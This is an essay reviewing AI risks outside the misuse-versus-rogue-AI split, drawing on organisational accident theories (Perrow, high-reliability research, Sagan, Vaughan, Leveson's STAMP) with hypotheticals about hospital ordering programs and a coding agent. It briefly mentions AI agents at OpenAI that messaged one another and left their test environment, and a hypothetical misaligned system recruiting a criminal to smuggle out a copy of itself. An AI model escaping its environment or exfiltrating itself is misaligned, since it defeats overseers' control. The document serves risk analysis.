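# Harms from AI that are neither misuse nor deliberate rebellion

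## What the division into misuse and rogue AI leaves out

People who study the dangers of AI often sort them into two kinds. Either a person uses an AI system to do harm, as when a criminal clones a voice to defraud someone's parents, or an AI system pursues its own goal against the people in charge of it. Some harms fit neither description. They can come from AI systems that affect one another in ways nobody planned, from companies that deploy a system early because a rival might do so first, or from people who gradually hand over decisions until they no longer control the result.

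Suppose four hospital groups buy their medicines from the same few factories. Each group installs a program that forecasts demand and orders early when supply looks tight, because the program wastes less stock than the clerks did. After a year without trouble, each group reassigns the pharmacist who checked the orders. Then a factory reports a two-day delay on a common antibiotic. One program orders a little extra. The other three detect the shrinking supply and order more, which makes supply look tighter still. Within a week, the four groups hold three months' stock, while small clinics that order by telephone have none. Nobody wanted a shortage, and every program did what its buyer had asked.

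Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A rogue AI knowingly pursues a goal against the intentions of those responsible for it. In a mistake, an AI system causes harm that neither it nor its makers or users intended or foresaw in the case at hand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a system that took a joke for serious advice and suggested glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. Structural risk arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single one at fault, as in the antibiotic shortage.

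Many writers use "misalignment" to mean rogue AI, but the word covers more. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. That includes telling someone to walk to a car wash, which the definitions above would class as a mistake.

The usual two-way division of AI risk has changed over time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. The usual pair was then accident and misuse, and a rogue AI counted as an accident because its makers had not wanted it. By 2024 misalignment had often replaced accident. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) remarked that his fellow speakers at an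 event disagreed on whether AI risk came in three types or four, but all accepted misuse and misalignment, which he described as AIs "autonomously deciding to do bad things". He went on to ask whether the field should drop the distinction. If misalignment is understood as he described it, the newer pair is narrower than the old one, because it has no category for accidents such as the pizza glue.

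### The argument for a structural perspective

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) made the best-known early objection to this division. It argues that people who think in terms of accident and misuse look only at the last step before the harm, at the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits, although the chain of causes is often much longer. The paper's example is the European railway network of 1914, which ran as designed and was not misused. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a world war.

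People who worry about misuse or accidents imagine that changing one agent would make the harm much less likely. The attacker could have different motives or no access, or the engineer could be more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from situations where changing one agent would make little difference. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. If one hospital group had kept its pharmacist, the other three programs would still have reacted to one another's orders.

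Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe two directions of causation. In one, AI changes the environment in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. This could lead to war even if neither side used autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put monopoly, lost jobs and eroded privacy in the same category because in each case AI changes the incentives of people and firms.

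The environment also changes how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. By their account, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

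The evidence for all this was thin in 2019. Historians still argue over the railways, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed that the plausibility of the nuclear scenario "remains to be seen". The Uber crash did happen, but it is an awkward example because identifiable engineers made a specific choice, and one stubborn colleague might have kept the brake on. It illustrates how incentives affect a safety decision better than it illustrates a risk that stays the same whichever agent one changes.

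### Three later classifications

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause. It attributes malicious use to intentional causes, the AI race to environmental or structural causes, organisational risks to accidental causes, and rogue AIs to causes within the AI system itself. Two of these four categories, the AI race and organisational risks, fall outside the division into misuse and rogue AI. In the AI race, competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, "despite this being in no one's best interest". Organisational risks are accidents inside the institutions that build and run AI, comparable to the Chernobyl and Challenger space shuttle disasters. These two categories can overlap, and the Uber engineers would fit both because they faced market competition as well as career pressure within the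 company.

Shah and his co-authors, who include Dafoe, group AI risks by remedy. Defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile AI system, and neither does much about harms that arise from the world's complexity or from bad incentives. The co-authors therefore use four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They warn that this "is not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover every risk.

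The report defines a misaligned system as one that "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent, but it counts harm as knowing whenever the reason for it lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. A chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user therefore counts as misalignment, and so does a lending model's bias against minority applicants, though few people would call that model a rogue. The report also gives two definitions of structural risk. The summary defines it as harm from many people, organisations or systems that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. The body adds that the cause must extend over so long a period that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract it. A selling spiral among trading programs that ends within minutes meets the summary's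 definition but not the body's.

Shah and colleagues set aside two of the four areas they name. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a developer cannot supply. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to keep mistakes from becoming severe. They say this holds "as long as we continue to apply" those precautions, which is a lot to assume, since the Uber engineers turned off a precaution they had. Shah and colleagues concede something similar about military AI, which competitive pressure could lead to being deployed despite the risks. Whether mistakes stay small therefore depends partly on incentives, and a plan that omits both areas does not address that connection.

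Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, subdivides only the structural part:

- Antecedent structural causes are conditions that exist before the AI does its damage, such as a race that leads a company to release an untested model.
- Antecedent AI system causes begin with the technology, as when recommendation algorithms gradually shift what people read and want.
- Deleterious feedback loops run both ways. Mistrust between the United States and China led to American limits on chip exports, the limits spurred a black market and faster Chinese chip-making, and the rivalry deepened.

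The first two items follow the directions of causation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. Kilian adds the loops because he thinks the interactions are often the main danger, though he admits that it can be hard to tell which cause came first. His categories also include much deliberate harm. For example, he lists the use of AI to design a bioweapon as an AI system cause.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Kilian |
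|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse, if against the developer's wishes | A direct risk that structure can worsen |
| Rogue AI | Rogue AIs, including systems that over-optimise a flawed objective | Misalignment, including flattery and statistical bias | A direct risk that structure can worsen |
| Mistake | Organisational risks, in part | Mistakes | A direct risk that structure can worsen |
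| Structural risk | AI race, and organisational risks in part | Structural risks | All three of his categories |

The two-way split between misuse and rogue AI has nearly disappeared from published lists of AI risks, but it survives in how people divide the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also has a systemic category, which covers mass unemployment, concentration of power and enfeeblement. But *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) analyses a tradeoff in which better alignment may make catastrophic misuse easier, and turns to social factors only at the end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists six catastrophic risks and notes that the leading laboratories' capability tests typically address three of them: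 weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control is on the list but is not one of those three.

### A kind of risk, or a way of looking at any risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a structural perspective, but others soon wrote about "structural risks" as though these could be listed. The difference matters to anyone trying to count them.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argued that structural risk is a perspective rather than a category. Looking at a risk structurally means asking how incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. This question applies to any risk, including a terrorist attack, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can instead ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk, or how much changing them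 would help. Clarke and Whittlestone still found two groupings useful: AI risks with structural causes, and risks that hardly look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. They noted that some cases in each group involve neither malice nor incompetence. In one such case, capable and decent people hand control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive.

One of the two authors later doubted the groupings as well. Replying to a reader who thought it wrong to describe the Uber crash as simply an accident, this author wrote that things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. One could file each case under whichever cause was "mostly" responsible, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. Chin handles this difficulty by giving every risk a value on several dimensions, including intent, the number of agents involved,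 and whether the path to harm is linear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists a sociotechnical category alongside AI-driven and AI-enabled risk, but cautions that all deployed AI operates in a sociotechnical setting.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI, the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, is structural, "like climate change". He objected to how the two usual categories assign responsibility. Calling a disaster an accident, he argued, makes it sound unforeseeable and so excuses developers who should have known better. The term "misuse" suggests that someone intended the disaster, but in his view almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and most people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large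 benefit to themselves.

Rohin Shah, later first author of the DeepMind report, replied to Krueger that the words have the opposite effect. He argued that "accident" invites blame when a company has deployed a product, as when people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still thought structural risk was often the better description. He worried that "accident" leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less so. He also added a note to his post saying that he objected less to the words "accident" and "misuse" than to their use as a pair that covers everything.

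Shah seems right about the words. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that President Carter's inquiry into the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. But Krueger's description of the cases still holds. There is a large middle ground of harm that people did not intend but could have avoided, and it will be hard to describe well in a vocabulary that confuses intent with blame.

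### What counts

An event belongs to the subject if nobody meant the harm and the AI system was not knowingly acting against those responsible for it. Both conditions concern intent rather than structure, because selecting incidents by their structural causes would guarantee finding structural causes in all of them. A test of intent includes a simple mistake with a single cause as well as the antibiotic shortage, and it leaves open whether incentives or interactions explain much.

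"Knowingly" has its everyday sense here, which is narrower than the one Shah and colleagues use. A system acts knowingly only if it had some representation that its makers or operators did not want the action and took it anyway. Written reasoning that showed this would be evidence, as would steps to hide the action. A flattering chatbot or a biased lending model does not qualify unless there is something like this in its case.

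Harms from negligence count as neither misuse nor rebellion, so the subject includes plenty of blameworthy conduct, such as the Uber brake. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post recommended a legal scale that runs from intent, through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about), to accident, which nobody could have expected. The subject starts at recklessness. A company that sells a product knowing it will injure people has all but intended the injury, but a company that knew only that it might, or should have known, has not.

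Mixed cases are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Or a laboratory in a hurry might skimp on security, and a thief might steal its model and use it for fraud. If the harm required a deliberate act by a person or a system, the whole event falls outside this category, however strongly other pressures contributed. The laboratory's hurry is still evidence about incentives. Where nobody can establish what a system knew, the event stays in doubt and supports neither side. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) gives a structural reading of an episode in which AI agents under test at OpenAI found ways to message one another and eventually got out of their test environment. That reading may be correct, but it depends on whether the agents knew they weren't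 allowed to do this.

Harm that passes the test can arrive by at least three routes, and one event may combine them.

The first is interaction between systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes risks that emerge from "unsafe combinations of safe components", and the four ordering programs are such a combination.

The division also leaves out deployment incentives. *alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the usual categories of AI risk, lists among their omissions the possibility that race dynamics encourage even "safe" actors to deploy AI unsafely. For example, a careful company might ship a half-tested model because a rival has announced a launch date.

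The remaining route is gradual delegation. Some researchers call it gradual disempowerment when it happens across a whole society. Fortunato observes that each decision to pass a task to an AI agent can be rational, yet together these decisions leave people with formal authority but little effective control. Managers in the hospital groups could still overrule any order, but they had moved the pharmacists who would have noticed which orders were wrong.

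## What research on organisational accidents predicts

Sociologists and engineers were explaining unintended harm long before AI was involved. Much of their work concerns organisational accidents, whose causes lie in how an organisation works as well as in the last person or part to fail. An automatic order was the immediate cause of the antibiotic shortage, but each hospital group had also reassigned the pharmacist who might have stopped the order. This section uses four theories from this research. They differ on whether anyone can prevent such accidents and which precautions help, so they lead to different expectations about AI.

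### Normal accidents

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a set of pumps stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps supplied water to the steam generators, which draw heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down within seconds, as their designers had intended. A reactor core stays hot after shutdown, however, and still needs cooling. The next two hours or so went like this:

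1. Emergency pumps started, but their water could not reach the steam generators because two valves were shut. Workers had closed them for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. A maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights.
2. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let it out. The valve should have closed again after a few seconds. It stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.
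3. A light in the control room told the operators that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found that the light showed only that the closing signal had gone out.
4. More emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor itself. The operators were watching the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure. It was rising, which normally meant that there was plenty of water, but steam was now pushing water out of the core and into the tank. Their training had taught them not to let the tank fill up, so they cut the emergency flow.
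5. The main coolant pumps started to shake because steam was passing through them. The operators switched them off to prevent damage. The top of the core came out of the water, and over half of the core melted.
6. After two hours and 22 minutes, someone closed a backup valve and the leak stopped.

Very little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people nearby received an average of about 1 millirem each, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

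Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the Three Mile Island reactor, blamed the operators for cutting the emergency water. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have stayed minor if they had left it on, but did not think this explained the fundamental causes. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had prepared a paper for the commission, argues that accidents of this kind will happen at some plant sooner or later, however good the equipment and the staff. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the staff could have dealt with any of the four if it had occurred by itself. Operators trained for accidents with one main cause because the possible combinations of failures were almost endless.

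Perrow's theory classifies systems along two axes, interactive complexity and coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways the operators do not expect or cannot see. An assembly line has little of this complexity, because a fault at one station has predictable effects on the rest. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another has more. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. A system can have one property without the other. A dam, for example, is tightly coupled but simple. Universities are complex, but their coupling is loose because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

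Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled. Complexity stops operators from understanding what is going on, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work it out. Such accidents may be rare, but Perrow called them normal because they come from the system's design, even when no one has done anything seriously wrong.

Perrow also thought that tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. In a tightly coupled system, someone at the top has to respond at once, because only people at the top can see the whole system. In a complex system, it is the people closest to the equipment who can make sense of a small, odd failure. Perrow saw no clear way to combine the two kinds of management without redesigning the system and accepting lower efficiency.

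This theory explains why Perrow distrusted extra safeguards. Each one adds a part that can fail or mislead, and that connects to the parts already there. The light at Three Mile Island was a safeguard that the plant had added after an earlier failure of the relief valve. The plant also had a backup cooling system, but the staff were afraid it would leak, so they vented radioactive gas instead. A Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant to recommend a gauge for the water level in the core, because it would make other problems worse. After the accident, the company told plants to keep the emergency water running. Perrow reports that this proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that the instructions then went back to something closer to the old ones.

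In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency water. No damage followed, because the plant was running at only nine per cent of capacity. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote a memo urging the company to alert other plants, but departments were still passing it around when Three Mile Island melted down. The manager who had the memo told the commission that the matter had been a low priority. Perrow had some sympathy with him, because power companies were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year and it had no reasonable way to analyse them. But an almost identical event, written up by the company's own engineer, was a much better warning than most. It is therefore hard to accept in this case Perrow's view that the warnings of a normal accident become warnings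 only afterwards.

A larger problem is how to tell which systems the theory covers. Perrow placed whole industries on his two axes by judgement. In a footnote to his 1984 book, he admitted that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes the footnote and adds that the chart does not match the accident record. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, though both are among Perrow's most dangerous systems. Mining scores low on his chart but has always been dangerous. The paper also classes chemical plants as manufacturing and uses them as evidence against him, which seems unfair because Perrow lists them separately as complex and tightly coupled.

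They argue more convincingly that engineers choose how much complexity and coupling to build in. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. Two nuclear plants can also differ, so it makes little sense to give the whole industry one score. Perrow likewise says that separation rules loosened the coupling in air traffic control. He also cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in the petroleum industry and, by his account, supported him. Complexity and coupling can therefore be measured, but someone has to measure them separately for each system.

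The theory is also hard to refute. Perrow did not count the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in all four. An investigator who looks hard enough will usually find such a mistake, and the case then no longer tests the theory. A long run without accidents does not refute it either, because Perrow expected normal accidents to be rare and catastrophes rarer still. In 1981 he gave nuclear power "another five or ten years of grace", but the NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident at an American commercial plant. Perrow did note one disappointment for the theory. Computers failed in many places when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

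### High-reliability organisations

A group at Berkeley studied high-reliability organisations, which seemed to contradict Perrow because they run hazardous technologies for long periods with very few serious accidents. The best-known study, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck, under time pressure, with fuel and weapons nearby. Rochlin and colleagues found the work so complicated that no one, on or off the ship, could know every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely. Crews wrote down little of what they knew and had to pass it on through constant training.

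The ship had a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues were surprised by how flexibly people worked from day to day. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear (the cables that catch a landing aircraft), while the officer in charge of flight operations watched over them. In air traffic control, La Porte and Paula Consolini found that extra people kept watch when traffic grew heavy. Both workplaces relied on redundancy, which Perrow regarded with suspicion, and on letting the people closest to a problem make the decision.

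Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned the findings into advice for managers. The essay *High reliability organizations* gives their five maxims: attend to weak signals of trouble, avoid simplifying too much, stay close to operations, keep the capacity to recover, and defer to expertise. Its example of oversimplification is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam struck the shuttle during launch, and senior NASA managers classed the strike with the many earlier debris strikes that had done no serious harm. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. On this theory, a better-run NASA might have saved them. Perrow would have expected some other combination of failures to cause an accident eventually.

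Leveson and colleagues object that the researchers picked organisations with good records and listed what those organisations did, without checking whether organisations with bad records did the same. In *Organizing for Reliability*, Roberts, one of the original researchers, concedes that the group studied units within larger organisations, and that these units did not necessarily represent the whole. An aircraft carrier's flight deck, for example, may be more reliable than its supply department.

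The original cases were also unusually favourable. La Porte and Consolini describe organisations whose people knew almost everything technical about their work and whose technology changed slowly. Safety was also close to being the purpose of the work. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel a day's flying in bad weather without losing customers. Even the sailor's right to call off a landing depends on the setting, because an aircraft at sea can fly round and try again. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. A company that deploys a new AI model works in less favourable conditions, because its engineers only partly understand the model and may replace it within months, and its customers are waiting for it.

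In *Safety-III* (2026), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the harsher claim that organisations that followed reliability principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past thirty years. She cites the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Her claim is not convincing as it stands, because the panel that examined BP's American refineries after Texas City found that the company had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its plants were safe. A company following the principles would have been preoccupied with failure. The case does suggest that a company can adopt the language of reliability without the practice, and that an outsider would find this hard to detect. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between theory and practice even in air traffic control, where some of the theory came from.

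### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. He thought this was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the organisation running the system seemed more likely than any other to achieve high reliability. Its commanders had large budgets, military discipline and every reason to avoid an accidental nuclear war.

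One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. One night, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

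Another case concerns redundancy. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been monitoring an early-warning radar there so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, they could find out whether the cause was an attack or a broken communications line. Sagan pointed out that if one of the bombs had exploded, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and its backup at the same time. This would have looked to them very much like the start of a Soviet attack.

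Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. Perrow credits him with adding to the theory that people in a complicated organisation can attend to only some of what happens, and that groups within it protect their own interests. As a result, training was often ineffective, and units sometimes drew the wrong lesson from an accident, or none. These failures to learn matter for the test because reliability researchers expect good organisations to learn from near misses.

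Leveson and colleagues are less sure that the test settles anything. They admire Sagan's collection, but say that, since no weapon detonated, it could show either that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked. They are right that the outcome alone cannot distinguish luck from good defences. What people did after each near miss is better evidence, because the two theories predict different responses, and this evidence fits the reliability researchers' theory less well. However, Sagan studied only one organisation, and mostly the times when things went wrong.

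### Drift towards the boundary

Perrow left Challenger out of his list of normal accidents, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan made it the main case for a different theory in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle's two booster rockets came in sections, and each joint had a pair of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. Vaughan followed what engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, did when it damaged them.

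In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The engineers looked for the cause and ran tests, which suggested that a ring could lose nearly twice as much material and still seal. Each joint also had a second ring behind the first. They judged the risk acceptable, and the next flights returned safely. When erosion appeared again in 1984, the engineers compared it with the erosion they had already accepted. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, they found soot where gas had got past a first ring. That spring, the first ring in one joint burned through, and gas damaged the second as well. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight that followed.

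On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night in the forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They suspected that cold rubber would seal too slowly, but their data was incomplete and NASA's managers challenged it. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died.

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them under pressure. Each review took the last accepted level of damage as its starting point, so no single decision looked like a large step. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a breach of safety norms comes to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. Leveson and colleagues emphasised the second ring more. It made people confident that the shuttle would survive if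 the first ring failed, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. The two explanations are compatible, since the second ring was one reason damage to the first seemed tolerable.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressures behind such changes in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily practice as a point that moves inside three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push practice away from bankruptcy by looking for savings, and staff push it away from overwork by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move it towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push it back, but people notice cost and effort every day, whereas the safety boundary is usually invisible.

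One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. As Leveson and colleagues summarise his analysis, different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, and none of them could see how their choices would combine. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own. The hospital example is similar, except that ordering programs made the decisions there instead of people.

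Leveson concludes from Rasmussen's model that people usually learn where the boundary is only by crossing it, and that most crossings do no harm. A nurse who skips a step and sees the patient recover learns to think the step is unnecessary, though the danger may be just as great as before. Leveson describes outpatient surgery units where hospitals added checklists, staffing ratios and pauses before operations, but staff often waived these precautions because they slowed the work down.

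Drift is easiest to see in hindsight. After Challenger exploded, earlier decisions about its O-rings looked like steps toward the explosion. But engineers had also accepted many other small departures from the design, and most of those caused no accident. Perrow argues that when investigators find two conditions present before an accident, they blame those conditions without checking the plants that had both and no accident. Some versions of the theory are also close to unfalsifiable. Leveson and colleagues write that if one event had not set off a given loss, another would have. That may be true of Challenger, but no one can test it by rerunning the launch.

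A fairer test would use dated records from before the accident showing that a precaution had weakened, for example through shorter reviews or more frequent waivers. Ideally, it would also use the same kind of records from organisations that had no accident. Such records are not always reliable. Leveson cites industries in which agencies rewarded groups for having the fewest accidents. People hid small incidents, so fewer were reported, and serious accidents increased.

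### Accidents as inadequate control

Perrow's definitions assume that an accident starts with something failing. Leveson has long argued that this is wrong because safety and reliability are different properties. A gun that always fires is reliable, but its safety depends on where someone points it. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to control a system well enough to keep it within safe limits.

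The model consists of loops in which a controller takes an action that changes some process, then uses feedback from the process to decide what to do next. The controller can be a person, a program or a government department. It also needs some idea of what state the process is in, and many accidents happen when that idea is wrong.

Leveson and colleagues illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they probably produced a brief false signal in its touchdown sensors. The engineers knew that unfolding legs did this, but the landing software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, and the craft fell to the surface. The legs, the software and the engines had all done what their specifications required.

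A similar loop exists when a person approves the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself. Suppose an online shop lets an agent maintain its software but requires an engineer to approve any command that deletes data. The engineer asks the agent to clear old accounts out of a test copy of the customer database. The week before, a colleague had edited a settings file, and the name of the test copy now points to the real database. The agent reports that it is about to delete 4,000 inactive test accounts. The command looks correct, so the engineer approves it, and 4,000 customers lose their accounts.

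| Part of the loop | Mars Polar Lander | Coding agent with an approver |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Landing software | The engineer |
| Model of the process | The craft has touched down | The agent is working on a test copy |
| Action | Shut off the engines | Approve the command |
| Process | The descent | The agent changing a database |
| Feedback | Signals from the leg sensors | The agent's report and the text of the command |

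No part of the shop's system broke. The agent ran the command it had described, and the approval step worked as designed. The engineer misunderstood the process, and none of the feedback could correct that misunderstanding.

An analyst using STAMP would list the ways the engineer's action could be unsafe. The engineer might approve something harmful, as happened here, or fail to stop a command already running. An approval might come at the wrong time, say before the nightly backup has finished. The approval might also last too long, if the engineer ticks a box that allows all similar commands and the agent then moves on to another task.

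Leveson, following Rasmussen, holds that people can rescue a system only if they can notice that something is wrong, get accurate information in time to act on it, and intervene. The engineer could do none of these. The screen showed the database's name but not which database it was. The agent wrote its report on the same false assumption, so reading the report more carefully would not have helped. Once the deletion began, there was no way to undo it.

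In another loop above this one, a manager decides which commands need approval and how many agents each engineer supervises. The pressures Rasmussen described would act on this loop first. The manager sees how much work gets done and whether anything has gone wrong lately, but not how long an engineer looks at each request. If requests rise from ten a day to two hundred, the engineer may spend only a few seconds on each, while the manager still believes a person checks every deletion.

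The model also helps to choose between remedies. A second approver would see the same name and the same report, and would probably make the same mistake. Challenger's second O-ring had the same weakness. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard. The shop could do that by taking away the agent's access to the real database. If the agent needs that access, the shop could hold deleted accounts for a week before erasing them, which also does not rely on the engineer being more alert.

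STAMP is hard to refute, because one can describe almost any accident as inadequate control. Leveson and colleagues report that, in their analysis of a NASA programme, attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than two per cent and badly harmed safety. This result came from a model rather than a comparison of real projects. Leveson also points to aviation, where accident rates fell a long way while engineers were using her kind of approach. But she picked aviation because it succeeded, and she and her co-authors criticise the reliability research for picking cases that way. STAMP seems most useful for finding out where to look. One can, however, use incident reports to test its claim that accidents often happen while every part is working properly.

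### What to look for in AI incidents

These theories were developed for nuclear plants, warships and spacecraft, although later writers have applied several of them to AI. The expectations below are therefore inferences, and they overlap. For example, the misleading light at Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory because it was a safeguard that added confusion, and it fits Leveson's equally well because it gave bad feedback. An incident favours one theory only when the others would have predicted something different.

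One difference between these theories is the role of commercial pressure. The accidents that best fit Perrow's theory happen without it, though he accepted that pressure produces more of the small failures that can combine. Drift requires lasting pressure from cost or workload, and a precaution that was once stronger. If a product causes harm on the day a company first releases it, practice has had little time to drift, at least with that product. Reliability research makes a claim about organisations rather than single events, so testing it requires comparing organisations that had few incidents with those that had many.

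People who rely on the two-way split between misuse and rogue AI implicitly predict that the harms that matter most will come from one of those two sources. Severe harm that no person or AI intended would be evidence against this prediction. Trivial mistakes would be weak evidence even if there were many, since Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to keep mistakes small. Any count used to test the prediction has to start from incidents of every kind, because a collection that excludes misuse and rogue AI can only contain harms from other sources. The count would also provide little evidence about future systems that are more able to act against their makers.

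| | Where incidents begin | What comes before them | Which fixes fail | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Small failures that combine in a complex, tightly coupled system | Scattered signals that make sense only afterwards | More alarms, backups and training for known failures | Incidents mostly have one clear cause, or are as common in simple, loosely coupled systems |
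| High-reliability organisations | Organisations that ignore weak signals or overrule their experts | Near misses that staff noticed and managers did not act on | New rules from people far from the work | Organisations with the recommended practices do no better than similar ones without them |
| Drift | Ordinary work under lasting pressure to save money or effort | Waivers, shorter checks and harmless breaches that become routine | Reminders and one-off campaigns that leave the pressure in place | Dated records show precautions holding steady or getting stronger before the harm |
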